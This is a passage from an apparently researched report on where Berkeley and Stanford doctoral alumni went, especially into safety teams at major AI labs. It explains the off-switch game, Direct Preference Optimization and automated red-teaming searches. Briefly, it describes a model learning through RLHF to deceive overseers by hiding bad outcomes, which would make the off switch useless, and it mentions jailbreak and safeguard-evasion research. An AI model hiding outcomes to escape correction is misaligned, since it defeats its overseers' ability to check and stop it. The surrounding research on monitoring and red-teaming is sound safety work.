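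| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | FAR AI (founder) | September 2026 | No |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | FAR AI | September 2026 | No |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Center for AI Safety (director) | September 2026 | No |
| Daniel Filan | Dates not given | MATS | September 2026 | No |
| Lawrence Chan | Left for METR by January 2023 | METR | September 2026 | No |
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Stanford faculty | September 2026 | No |
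| Jaime Fernandez Fisac | 2013–2018 | Princeton faculty | September 2026 | No |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | MIT faculty | September 2026 | No |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Cruise, self-driving cars | September 2026 | No |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Hortus AI | September 2026 | No |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Meta | September 2026 | No |
| Scott Emmons | Finished, dates not given | Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Probably |
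| Erik Jenner | From 2022 | Google DeepMind, AGI Safety & Alignment | July 2025 | Yes |
| Micah Carroll | From 2020, on leave | OpenAI, safety team | December 2025 | Yes |

Of the 15 listed alumni, only Shah and Toyer (13%) have a stated safety job at a lab. If Dennis and Watkins also work on safety, the share is 27%. Dennis designs methods that automatically build difficult training environments for AI systems, and Watkins studied ways for people to supervise AI agents. Researchers in either subject could work on a safety team or on general model building.

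The three additions come from other sources. Erik Jenner moved to Google DeepMind in February 2025, according to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers (MATS, *Erik Jenner*). Micah Carroll is on OpenAI's safety team, where he works on AI deception and ways to monitor models, according to his own MATS profile (MATS, *Micah Carroll*). Emmons has a Berkeley doctorate and describes his interest as the theory and practice of alignment. He also co-wrote a July 2025 paper with Korbak, Balesni and colleagues on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

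Counting these three, at least four of 18 people (22%) have safety jobs at labs, or five (28%) if Emmons is included. This share is probably too high. A student who moves to a well-known lab is easier to find than one who moves to a small company, and some of the other people on CHAI's list of current students may have left too.

CHAI also lists three former postdocs. Alex Turner, a research fellow there in 2022 and 2023 after a doctorate at Oregon State University, works on Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team. Karthika Mohan and Erdem Biyik became professors. Turner's postdoc puts him in the core count, which also includes all the former CHAI students in safety jobs. By contrast, most of the Berkeley and Stanford ties among Anthropic's early staff were outside computer science.

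The destinations also changed over time. Of the seven listed students who had left by the end of 2021, three became professors and only Shah is at a lab. Of the seven who left from 2022 on, three are at labs and none is a professor. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *CHAI Congratulates New Alumni*, a notice from 2021, lists five people leaving that year. Two were becoming professors, and the other three were going to Cruise, a master's course and Google Research.

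One likely reason for the change is that the labs had more safety jobs to offer. Another is that language models had become the main subject of AI research, and the labs had the best ones. Even with the additions, about as many of CHAI's doctoral students still went to safety non-profits as to safety teams at labs. Gleave, for example, had worked at DeepMind with Leike and Irving, according to the Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*, and then co-founded a research organisation instead.

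### Rohin Shah and Sam Toyer

Shah began his doctorate on program synthesis, in which computers write programs from a description of what they should do. He joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. There he worked on systems that help a user without knowing at first what the user wants. He also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of other people's research. He finished his doctorate in 2020 and went to DeepMind.

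By August 2024 Shah was one of four leaders of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team, with Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. The company described it as its main team for technical work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster. The team had two parts: AGI Alignment, which included interpretability, and Frontier Safety, which tested models for dangerous capabilities. It grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August.

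A reply in the comments on Google DeepMind's post put the team at 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted. If Turner had joined by then, he and Shah made up between 4% and 7% of it. Berkeley's share could have been higher, because nobody has published where the rest of the team trained. Jenner joined six months later.

Shah leads the team, according to 2026 posts on the Alignment Forum. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, he argued that ordinary alignment methods will probably prevent a catastrophe. He said a model trained on tasks lasting a week or a month could learn to cheat for a high score over that time. But taking over the world would require much longer-term goals, and he saw no strong argument that training produces those by default. He still considers such goals plausible enough to work on. Christiano, another Berkeley graduate, is much more worried.

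Shah became worried about systems whose arguments people can't follow. He thinks current models are not yet capable enough to test the methods meant for those systems, so he doesn't take much comfort from how well today's models behave.

Toyer's path was more direct. He finished his doctorate in 2024 and went to OpenAI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) page *Sam Toyer* lists Stuart Russell as his advisor and his interest as agents that can infer their owners' preferences and act on them. His first degree was from the Australian National University, where Marcus Hutter had supervised two of DeepMind's early safety researchers, but Toyer's projects there were on computer vision and planning. Filan is the CHAI alumnus who worked directly with Hutter, in a 2016 study with Tom Everitt and Mayank Daswani of when an AI would rewrite its own goals.

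### The off-switch game

Much of CHAI's early research concerned machines that are unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell and his advisors, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, gave the idea a simple form in 2017 with the off-switch game. A robot has a plan and doesn't know how much the plan is worth to the human it works for. It has three choices:

- Carry out the plan at once, disabling its off switch so that the human can't interfere.
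- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the plan and wait, leaving the switch working. The human knows what the plan is worth and switches the robot off if it is harmful.

Suppose the robot assigns a 75% probability to the plan being worth 40 to the human and a 25% probability to it being worth −60.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (75%) | If the plan is bad (25%) | Expected value |
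|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 40 | −60 | 15 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 40 | 0 | 30 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting at once, because the human prevents the harm and allows the benefit. In general, if u is the plan's value to the human and E is the average over everything the robot considers possible, then:

value of acting = E[u]

value of waiting = E[max(u, 0)]

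The larger of u and 0 is never less than either. So waiting is never worse than either alternative, and it is better whenever the robot thinks u could be positive or negative. As the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarises the result, a robot uncertain about the value of outcomes is more likely to let a human turn it off.

A robot that is certain the plan is good, even if it is wrong, expects a payoff of 40 whether it acts or waits, so it has no reason to keep the off switch. The game shows that the right kind of uncertainty makes a machine accept correction, but not how to build a machine that stays uncertain about the right things.

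If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting in the example is worth 30 − 45e, which is better than acting at once as long as the human is wrong less than a third of the time. A more confident robot needs a more reliable human before it will defer. If the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 35 and waiting is worth 38 − 41e, so waiting is better only if the human is wrong less than about 7% of the time.

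Of this research, the dependence on the human's judgment shows most clearly in the alumni's later work. The labs' standard methods don't use the game itself, and an ordinary reward predictor gives each answer a single score with no measure of uncertainty. But Emmons helped work out how RLHF can lead a model to deceive people when it observes more than they do. In the example, a robot that hid every bad outcome would get every plan approved. Waiting would then be worth 15, the same as acting at once, and the off switch would be useless.

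Google DeepMind's researchers are working on the same weakness by trying to read models' reasoning. In *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay on the DeepMind Institute's site in September 2026, Shah and Dragan argue that written reasoning lets people watch for scheming and deception, and that developers must work to keep it readable. Jenner has also worked on monitoring written reasoning. The paper by Korbak and colleagues had at least nine authors who worked at Google DeepMind, three of whom, Shah, Emmons and Jenner, had been doctoral students at CHAI.

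This is fairly good evidence that the people and the concern moved together, but weaker evidence that the concern came from CHAI, because Irving and Leike, neither of whom trained there, were working on how to help people judge AI systems at about the same time.

### Anca Dragan's move to Google DeepMind

Dragan has had more authority over a lab's safety work than almost anyone else from Berkeley, but she is in neither count because she was a professor there and earned her doctorate, in robotics, at Carnegie Mellon. In *Anca Dragan*, a biography on the conference-talk site Underline, she describes alignment as one of her lab's core problems since it began. Her students used several kinds of feedback to teach robots and other AI systems what people want, while tracking how uncertain the systems were.

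She took leave from Berkeley to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and was in the job by August 2024. Her teams are responsible for the safety of the current Gemini models and for preparing for more capable ones. Their work covers everyday harms, catastrophic risks, resistance to deliberate attacks and differences in what people value. Shah's team is part of this group.

The two have often written together. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), Dragan, Shah and colleagues explain the company's approach to safety for a general audience. Dragan's profile on the FAR AI website, *Anca Dragan*, still listed her posts at both Google DeepMind and Berkeley in July 2026.

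There is little sign that Dragan's students followed her to Google DeepMind. Shah arrived about four years before she appears in the team's leadership. Emmons and Jenner came later, but they were Russell's students, though both would have known Dragan through CHAI, where she is one of the lead researchers. Carroll, whom she and Russell advised jointly, went to OpenAI. Chan, another joint student, went to METR, and Hadfield-Menell went to MIT before Dragan's move. Biyik, a postdoc under Dragan and Russell, went to the University of Southern California.

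Dragan says in her biography that her former students went to faculty jobs at four universities and to companies including DeepMind, Waymo and Meta. She doesn't name them, so this section may omit some who joined Google DeepMind. Judging by the available names, she seems to have been one of a few people from CHAI who joined colleagues already at Google DeepMind, rather than a professor who brought her lab with her.

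### The robustness students

Several Berkeley groups studied robustness to unusual or misleading inputs. Jacob Steinhardt worked on it as a professor of statistics and computer science. Dawn Song and David Wagner came to it from computer security, where researchers routinely ask how an attacker would break a system.

Steinhardt's group has no public alumni list comparable to CHAI's. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists 80 publications and all their authors, but an author isn't necessarily a student. Neel Nanda, for example, co-wrote a 2023 interpretability paper with Chan and Steinhardt and was at Google DeepMind by July 2025, but he never did a doctorate at Berkeley. The table therefore includes only people with other evidence of their training and is certainly incomplete.

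| Name | Berkeley advisors | Latest job found | Date of evidence | Safety staff at a lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Jones | Steinhardt | Anthropic | April 2025 | Probably |
| Alexander Wei | Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Steinhardt | OpenAI, reasoning research | July 2025 | No |
| Dan Hendrycks | Song and Steinhardt | Center for AI Safety (director) | September 2026 | No |
| Eric Wallace | Dan Klein and Song | OpenAI | April 2024 | Probably |
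| Nicholas Carlini | Wagner | Anthropic | June 2026 | Yes |

Jones studied mathematics and computer science at Stanford to master's level before starting a doctorate with Steinhardt, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jones*. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik JONES* (2025) lists him as a researcher at Anthropic.

Meta's *Alexander Wei*, a notice about a fellowship he held in 2022, lists Wei's three advisors. As a student he co-wrote *Jailbroken*, a 2023 paper on why safety-trained models still comply with some harmful requests. In July 2025 he announced that an OpenAI model had reached a gold-medal score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. His case shows why a dissertation topic is poor evidence that someone works in safety. Wallace was first author of an April 2024 OpenAI paper on training models to prioritize a developer's instructions over text from less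 trusted sources. Collin Burns, who wrote several papers with Steinhardt, left his doctorate to join OpenAI.

The two tables overlap because CHAI also lists Hendrycks as an alumnus and Steinhardt as an affiliate. Counting each person once and including Turner, six people from the two streams clearly have safety jobs at labs, and three more (Emmons, Jones and Wallace) probably do. Of these nine, four were at Google DeepMind, three at OpenAI and two at Anthropic. This information dates from April 2024 to September 2026, so some may have moved.

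Hendrycks is the best-known person in the second table who never joined a safety team at one of the three labs. He came to Berkeley from the University of Chicago in 2018 and studied how models perform on inputs unlike their training data. ML Anthology lists eight papers he wrote with Steinhardt, all co-authored by Song. One of them, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from law to elementary mathematics. The labs used the test for years to compare their models, a kind of influence that employee counts don't measure.

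Counting only doctorates probably leaves out another route into Anthropic. Saurav Kadavath, second author on *Constitutional AI*, had earlier co-written a robustness paper with Hendrycks, Song and Steinhardt. He doesn't seem to have been a doctoral student, so he probably belongs in neither count.

### Nicholas Carlini, from computer security to Anthropic

Carlini worked on adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate changes that cause a neural network to make a mistake, such as mislabelling a photograph that looks unchanged to a person. By 2016 researchers had proposed defensive distillation, a defence in which one network learns from another's probabilities instead of from plain labels. Carlini and Wagner devised an attack that defeated it, and their method later broke other defences. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nicholas Carlini*, Wagner was his advisor and his thesis was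 titled *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*.

Nicholas Carlini received his doctorate in 2018 and studied the security and privacy of machine learning at Google Brain, according to his USENIX conference biography, *Nicholas Carlini, Google*. He became part of Google DeepMind when Google Brain and DeepMind merged in 2023. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced that he was leaving after seven years and joining Anthropic "for a year" to continue his research on adversarial machine learning.

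He seems to have stayed longer. MATS's *Nicholas Carlini* still listed him at Anthropic in June 2026, 15 months later, although the text below his name described him as a Google DeepMind researcher. The programmer Simon Willison's *12 posts tagged “nicholas-carlini”* mentions a 2026 report that Carlini was meeting US Commerce Department officials with two Anthropic colleagues. One was Dave Orr, who had helped lead Google DeepMind's safety team in 2024 and by then headed safeguards at Anthropic.

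Carlini did security research at Google, and it is debatable whether that made him safety staff. He clearly qualifies from March 2025, because his listed subjects at Anthropic include deceptive models and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). He is in the wide count, and also belongs in the core count if Wagner's security group is treated as part of BAIR.

### Searching for a model's failures

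Security researchers had long used programs to look for inputs that crash other programs. Jones applied a similar approach to language models in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), which he wrote with Dragan, Aditi Raghunathan and Steinhardt.

A tester who wants to know whether a model ever insults a polite user can write a few hundred polite messages by hand, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words and parts of words allows 125 trillion possible messages just three items long. An automated search gives a message a high score when it is polite and the model's reply is insulting. The search makes small changes to the message, keeps those that raise the score, and repeats.

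The search can make progress before it finds a single insult. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so the program can detect when a change makes an insult slightly more likely, even if the model would still answer politely. The program can use this information, which a person reading only the replies wouldn't have, to guide its search.

The method can prove that a model is able to misbehave, but a search that finds nothing may only mean that the program looked in the wrong place. It can also turn up odd strings of words that no real user would type, and a developer then has to decide how much they matter.

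At Anthropic, Jones moved from finding failures to estimating how often they will happen. His page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), written with Leike, Kaplan, Ethan Perez and others. The paper uses the results of small tests to predict how models will behave across far more conversations. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of showing it, but the misbehaviour would happen about 100 times in 100 million conversations with the public.

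Jones clearly continued his Berkeley research at Anthropic. His dblp entries for early 2026 include a paper on red-teaming a model's character and another on getting around safeguards. He also continued to publish with his Berkeley advisor. In 2025, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt published a paper on how someone could misuse several models together even if each was safe on its own. By then Dragan was at Google DeepMind and Jones at Anthropic.

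## Stanford language and machine learning doctorates at the labs, 2016 to 2026

Stanford's language researchers mostly learned to build language models and measure what they could do. Those who joined the labs usually continued that work, and few took safety jobs. The best evidence is the Stanford NLP Group's alumni page of February 2025, which lists 87 former doctoral students. Nine (10%) were at the three labs: three at Anthropic, two at OpenAI and four at Google DeepMind. Only Jesse Mu's entry mentions a safety team.

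### Former doctoral students of the NLP Group

The table lists those nine people and three others whom newer sources place at one of the labs.

| Name | Doctoral department | Entry in February 2025 | Latest job found | Date of evidence | Safety staff at a lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Mu | Computer science | Anthropic, alignment team | Anthropic | May 2026 | Yes |
| Sam Bowman | Linguistics | New York University | Anthropic, technical AI safety | September 2026 | Yes |
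| Rohan Taori | Computer science | Anthropic | Anthropic | February 2025 | Unclear |
| Alex Tamkin | Computer science | Anthropic | UC San Diego faculty | May 2026 | No |
| Eric Mitchell | Computer science | OpenAI | OpenAI | June 2026 | No safety role named |
| Ananya Kumar | Computer science | OpenAI | Meta | November 2025 | No |
| Sang Michael Xie | Computer science | Meta | OpenAI, synthetic data and reinforcement learning | September 2026 | No |
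| Kelvin Guu | Statistics | Google AI | Google DeepMind, language models | Undated | No |
| Drew Arad Hudson | Computer science | DeepMind | DeepMind | February 2025 | No safety role named |
| Urvashi Khandelwal | Computer science | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | February 2025 | No safety role named |
| Abi See | Computer science | DeepMind | DeepMind | February 2025 | No safety role named |
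| Yun-Hsuan Sung | Electrical engineering | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | February 2025 | No safety role named |

According to the latest information, at least ten of the 87 (11%) work at the three labs, and two (2%) have confirmed safety jobs. The number at the labs could be higher because ten more entries list Google Brain or another part of Google.

At CHAI, two of 15 former doctoral students (13%) had confirmed safety jobs at a lab. The comparison is a little unfair to Stanford because the NLP Group's list includes people who graduated long before such jobs existed. But even among the group's ten alumni at the labs, most have no known safety role.

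Mu and Tamkin both studied under Noah Goodman, a professor of psychology and computer science. In 2022 they co-wrote a paper on a problem close to alignment, which is that training examples often fit more than one rule. If a model has seen only red squares and blue circles, for example, those examples don't show whether colour or shape matters until someone labels a blue square. They studied whether a model could pick out the examples that would resolve this kind of ambiguity. Mu was still at Anthropic in May 2026, according to the alumni list of Goodman's lab, CoCoLab, but it doesn't name his team.

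Tamkin's work at Anthropic is harder to classify. On his website in December 2025, he listed a privacy-preserving system for analysing how people use Claude, an index of AI's economic effects, and Artifacts, which lets people work on documents and code with the model. The first two are research on AI's effects and the third is a product.

He had also done interpretability research. His profile on the FAR AI website, *Alex Tamkin*, describes a 2023 method that makes each layer of a network represent its state as a list of codes, each either on or off, which is easier to study than thousands of continuous numbers. The profile still lists him at Anthropic, but CoCoLab's dated list places him at UC San Diego, so the table follows CoCoLab.

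Kumar moved from safety to model building. The Org's profile of Ananya Kumar lists an early job at DeepMind that included machine learning safety, then a Stanford doctorate. Kumar's doctoral research partly concerned robustness, including why further training can make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs. From July 2023 to October 2025, Kumar worked at OpenAI on the reinforcement learning behind its reasoning models. Xie also did some doctoral research on robustness, then worked on Meta's Llama models before moving to OpenAI.

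Yann Dubois, who was still a doctoral student in the NLP Group in February 2025, now co-leads OpenAI's Post-training Frontiers team. The Transcript Desk reports in *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that his team led the post-training of the company's reasoning models, including GPT-5.5. *dan's lab*, the alumni list of the NLP professor Dan Jurafsky, lists four people who left in 2025 or 2026. Two took faculty jobs, one stayed at Stanford as a research scholar, and one joined Together AI, which is not one of the three labs.

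### Postdocs and societal impacts

The NLP Group's page also lists 41 former postdocs, three of whom (7%) were at the labs in February 2025. Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras were at OpenAI, but the page doesn't name their teams. Esin Durmus was on Anthropic's societal impacts team. No newer source confirms where any of the three works in 2026.

Durmus earned her doctorate at Cornell under Claire Cardie and then did a postdoc at Stanford with Jurafsky and Tatsunori Hashimoto. The postdoc puts her in the core count if she qualifies as safety staff. On her website in November 2024, she described research on which values AI systems should have and how to test those values' effect on a model's behaviour.

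Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes the team as studying how AI affects people, and lists it separately from alignment, interpretability and the Frontier Red Team. In April 2024, Anthropic advertised a job on the team, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts*, measuring traits of its models that matter to society or policy. By February 2026, it was advertising another job on the team, building evaluations of whether Claude responds safely. The later job fits the definition of safety staff, but the earlier one fits only partly, so Durmus is a borderline case.

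The alumni lists also miss some people. Mitchell L. Gordon, who has a Stanford doctorate in computer science, isn't on the NLP Group's page, and a search of language or robotics groups wouldn't find him. In December 2025 he was both an MIT professor and a researcher at OpenAI, and described his subject as systems and evaluations for AI alignment and safety, so he belongs in the core count.

### Sam Bowman's route through New York University

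Bowman came to Stanford to study phonology, the sound systems of languages. He told his former advisor Chris Potts in an interview (Potts, 2023, *Podcast episode*) that a guest lecture changed his direction. Richard Socher, another doctoral student in the NLP Group, spoke about neural networks that combine words step by step along a sentence's grammatical structure. Bowman found that he had something to say about the results and switched to language processing.

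He finished his doctorate in 2016. Potts, in *Group*, lists him under linguistics, with Christopher Manning as co-chair of his committee. The linguistics listing keeps him out of the core count, although his dissertation was on neural networks. He went straight to a faculty job at New York University.

Sam Bowman started at Anthropic in June 2022, according to The Org's page on him. He initially worked there on sabbatical, and he led an Alignment Research Group at New York University from 2022 to 2024. By June 2024 he was spending most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic. The group works on alignment and the welfare of AI systems, mainly through evaluation, according to his March 2026 MATS profile. In September 2026, the Foresight Institute's page on him still listed him as on long-term leave from the university.

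Bowman counts toward Stanford's feeder share because New York University employed him but didn't train him. But he had been a professor there for about six years before he joined Anthropic, and his known work on alignment dates from that job. He also worked there with Ethan Perez, a New York University graduate who later joined Anthropic. New York University was therefore arguably his route into safety, though Stanford deserves credit for his research skills. A count based on previous employers would assign him to New York University alone.

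### Why training in language evaluation was useful

Bowman's best-known doctoral project was a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Neural networks needed far more examples than existed. One of the larger collections had about 5,000 training examples, and Bowman recalled that none of the ten or so best entries in a competition built around it used a neural network.

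Bowman paid people on the internet to write new sentences. The technical meaning of "contradiction" is hard to explain, so he and his colleagues told the workers to imagine photographs. Two sentences contradicted each other if they couldn't plausibly both be captions for the same photograph. The workers never saw any photographs, because an image might have given them information that the neural network wouldn't have. Bowman spent eight to ten weeks checking answers, clarifying the instructions and banning careless workers, and ended up with about 500,000 pairs of sentences.

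Collecting human comparisons for RLHF requires much the same skill. Someone who has run a large labelling project is more likely to notice when workers are answering a different question from the intended one, as some apparently did in OpenAI's 2019 experiments on summaries.

Language researchers had also encountered misleading test scores. Many of Bowman's pairs described children or dogs in a park or on a beach. A model could score well by learning, for example, that a sentence about a dog and a Frisbee usually implies being outdoors. Bowman and his colleagues at New York University therefore built a second dataset from ten kinds of text, such as news articles and telephone calls. Models could train on five kinds but were tested on all ten.

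Bowman was surprised that the models did about as well on unfamiliar kinds of text as on familiar ones. He still doesn't know why, but he suspects that the same shortcuts worked on both. Safety evaluators face a harder version of this problem, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently with the public.

Bowman later helped Perez with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Such a task would be a warning that a problem might grow as models improved. The organisers gave several third prizes, but no entry met the standard for first prize.

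Bowman's Stanford colleagues had similar interests. Schmidt Sciences' *Percy Liang* says Liang now aims to make language models understandable through "rigorous benchmarking". Developers need good tests to find out whether a new model is more capable as well as whether it is safe. Training in this kind of testing helps explain why the labs hired Stanford's language researchers, though it gave them no particular reason to choose safety.

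It also depends on what counts as safety. Bowman told Potts that building an AI system means first teaching it how the world and language work and then communicating what it should do. He called the second step alignment. Potts objected that "alignment" was a "weird and confusing branding" for what everyone in AI already does, and that the word obscures whose wishes the system should follow.

Bowman answered that the term "alignment" is most useful for future systems, which might be able to do a task and still not do it. He said researchers often leave the question of whose wishes a system should follow to people who work on governance, though he wasn't completely sure that question could be separated from the technical work. By his definition, Dubois's post-training work would be alignment, and Stanford's share of the labs' safety staff would be larger. The counts here include only people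 whose jobs have safety as their stated purpose.

### Direct Preference Optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), one of Stanford's most influential contributions to training language models, introduced a way to train a model on human comparisons without a separate reward predictor or reinforcement learning. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell, who contributed equally, were doctoral students. The other three authors, Stefano Ermon, Christopher Manning and Chelsea Finn, were Stanford professors.

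The derivation of the method, known as DPO, starts from what RLHF tries to achieve. For a prompt x and an answer y, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises the average of:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x) )

Here r is the reward, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀ is the model before this training. The second term is RLHF's usual penalty for drifting, with strength β. The solution is a formula that researchers already knew:

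π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) ÷ β ) ÷ Z(x)

The best model, π\*, multiplies the original probability of each answer by a number that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is hard to use directly because calculating Z(x) requires adding up a term for every possible answer.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

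In the rule that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), so subtracting one reward from the other removes it. The loss for one comparison, where a person preferred answer w to answer l, is then:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(w|x) ÷ π₀(w|x) ) − β · log( π(l|x) ÷ π₀(l|x) ) )

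The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference into a predicted probability that the person prefers w. The penalty is the same as the one used to train a reward predictor, except that the language model itself supplies the rewards.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the original model gives each half the time. A person prefers A, and β is 0.5. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the difference is 0, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the model to 80% A and 20% B, the ratios become 1.6 and 0.4. The difference is then 0.5 × log(1.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.69, the predicted chance is 67% and the loss falls to 0.41.

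If the model had instead moved to 20% A and 80% B, the predicted chance would be 33% and the loss 1.10. The correction during training would also be twice as large, because its size is proportional to 1 minus the predicted chance. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

People often disagree, and the loss accounts for this. If 73% of people prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A 88% of the time. RLHF has the same optimum when the two answers' rewards differ by 1. But if every label favours A, the loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches 100%, whatever the value of β, so the penalty for drifting no longer holds that probability at a fixed level below 100%.

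The researchers tested DPO on models with up to six billion parameters. For Reddit posts, GPT-4 picked DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. For news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 picked DPO's summaries over human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

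A lab with more experience of PPO might have got better results from it in these tests. For dialogue, the researchers tried a publicly available model trained with PPO and couldn't find a setting that made it better than the model it started from. The Stanford team depended on the labs for data, including Anthropic's collection of 170,000 rated dialogues.

DPO's main advantage was that small research groups could use it. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF when the DPO paper came out in May 2023. They needed until about that autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work, after which open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 used it. By 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning guide had a section on DPO, according to the *‘preference learning’ directory* on Gwern Branwen's website.

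Researchers soon produced many variants of DPO. Geng and Lambert (2026) name six in *Research in the Wild* and describe an experiment with weak training data. A model scored 76.0% on a mathematics test before training on that data, 46.4% after ordinary training on it, and 81.5% after training on it with DPO. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so the preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one.

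### Where Finn's students went

None of DPO's three student authors is known to have a safety job. By June 2026 Mitchell was at OpenAI and Sharma was at Google DeepMind, according to the *Lab Members* page of Finn's group, the Stanford IRIS Lab. Rafailov was at Thinking Machines, which Schulman had joined in 2025.

Mitchell's doctoral research was partly about correcting language models after training. A programmer can fix a bug in ordinary software by editing the source code, but Stanford HAI's *How do we fix and update large language models* explains that developers don't know which of a model's billions of parameters to change. Mitchell thanks both the IRIS Lab and the NLP Group in his dissertation. He is on both alumni lists, so any combined total should count him only once.

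Finn's group works largely on robot learning, and many of her former students joined robotics companies or founded their own firms. The table covers all 14 former doctoral students listed on the page.

| Destination in June 2026 | Former doctoral students |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Annie Xie, Allan Zhou, Archit Sharma |
| OpenAI | Eric Mitchell |
| Google, division not named | Tianhe Yu |
| Other companies | Suraj Nair (Toyota Research Institute), Evan Liu (Generally Intelligent), Kaylee Burns (Waymo), Rafael Rafailov (Thinking Machines), Kyle Hsu (Tesla) |
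| Their own companies | Frederik Ebert, Alexander Khazatsky, Tony Zhao |
| Not stated | Zipeng Fu |

Four of the 14 (29%) were at the three labs, a much higher share than the NLP Group's, but the page describes none of them as safety staff. Liu's entry seems to be out of date, as he now works on post-training for Gemini at Google DeepMind. Counting him would raise the total to five of 14 (36%).

The two groups together have 100 former doctoral students, counting Mitchell once. According to the latest information, at least 14 were at one of the three labs, and only Mu and Bowman clearly had safety jobs. Some of the other 12 may do safety work that no public page mentions, but the usual path from these groups is into research on making models more capable or useful, as it was for Mitchell, Xie and Liu.

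People also move from the labs to Stanford. Nathan Hu, a former undergraduate in Finn's lab, worked at Anthropic and then returned to Stanford for a doctorate.

### The statistics department

Only one of the NLP Group's 87 former doctoral students, Guu, has a doctorate in statistics. LLMpeople lists him under Cohere but describes him as a research leader at Google DeepMind who works on post-training and on making models' answers factual. Factual accuracy matters for safety, but his stated job is building better language models.

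The same site lists Carlos Riquelme at Google Brain. He has a Stanford doctorate in statistical machine learning, but the site doesn't name his department. His research is on making models more efficient. Neither man's profile mentions a safety role, so there are no confirmed Stanford statistics doctorates among the labs' safety staff.

Safety teams hire statisticians such as Alex Cloud, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who has a statistics doctorate from North Carolina State University, according to MATS. Stanford's statistics students may also have reached the labs through groups other than Finn's and the NLP Group, and these lists would miss them.

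## Internships, residencies and fellowships as hiring routes

Alumni lists give people's jobs but seldom how they got them. Several of the Berkeley and Stanford students at the labs started in temporary posts. OpenAI took on interns within months of its launch, and all three labs have since offered fellowships or student posts, though they designed some for people from outside AI.

### OpenAI's interns of 2016

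OpenAI announced 14 temporary researchers in 2016, in three batches. Timelines Wiki dates the first to 31 March. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a record of the company's posts on the forum Hacker News, dates the others to 25 May and 16 August.

The first batch was the summer group of seven that included Chen, Duan and Ho. In May, Brockman added Christiano and Prafulla Dhariwal. He didn't call either an intern, but MIRI (2016), an AI safety institute in Berkeley, reported that Christiano had joined as one. In August, OpenAI added five people who would stay for "a more limited period of time".

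Seven of the 14 (50%) had joined full-time by January 2017, according to Brockman: Christiano, Chen, Duan, Ho, Dhariwal, Catherine Olsson and Rein Houthooft. Two of the others were unlikely to take a permanent job that winter, because Eric Price was already a professor in Texas and Igor Mordatch had a faculty job waiting at Carnegie Mellon. Without them, the conversion rate is 58% (7/12). Any interns OpenAI never announced would lower the rate.

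Four of the seven interns who stayed (57%) had been doctoral students at Berkeley or Stanford: Christiano, Chen, Duan and Ho. Of the other 40 permanent staff OpenAI had named by then, six (15%) are in the wide count. Former interns therefore made up 15% of the named permanent staff but 40% of those known to have come from Berkeley or Stanford.

OpenAI already knew some of these interns, or people close to them. Brockman had known Christiano since college. According to OpenAI's *Welcome, Pieter and Shivon!*, Chen and Duan's advisor, Abbeel, had been helping the founders since before the company existed. He joined full-time less than four weeks after OpenAI announced his students' internships. So OpenAI may have used the internships more to try out people it already had in mind than to find new ones.

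Only Christiano was known for work on safety. Olsson moved into safety later, at Anthropic. Joshua Achiam also went from a Berkeley doctorate into safety, through an internship in 2017.

### What each side gets from an internship

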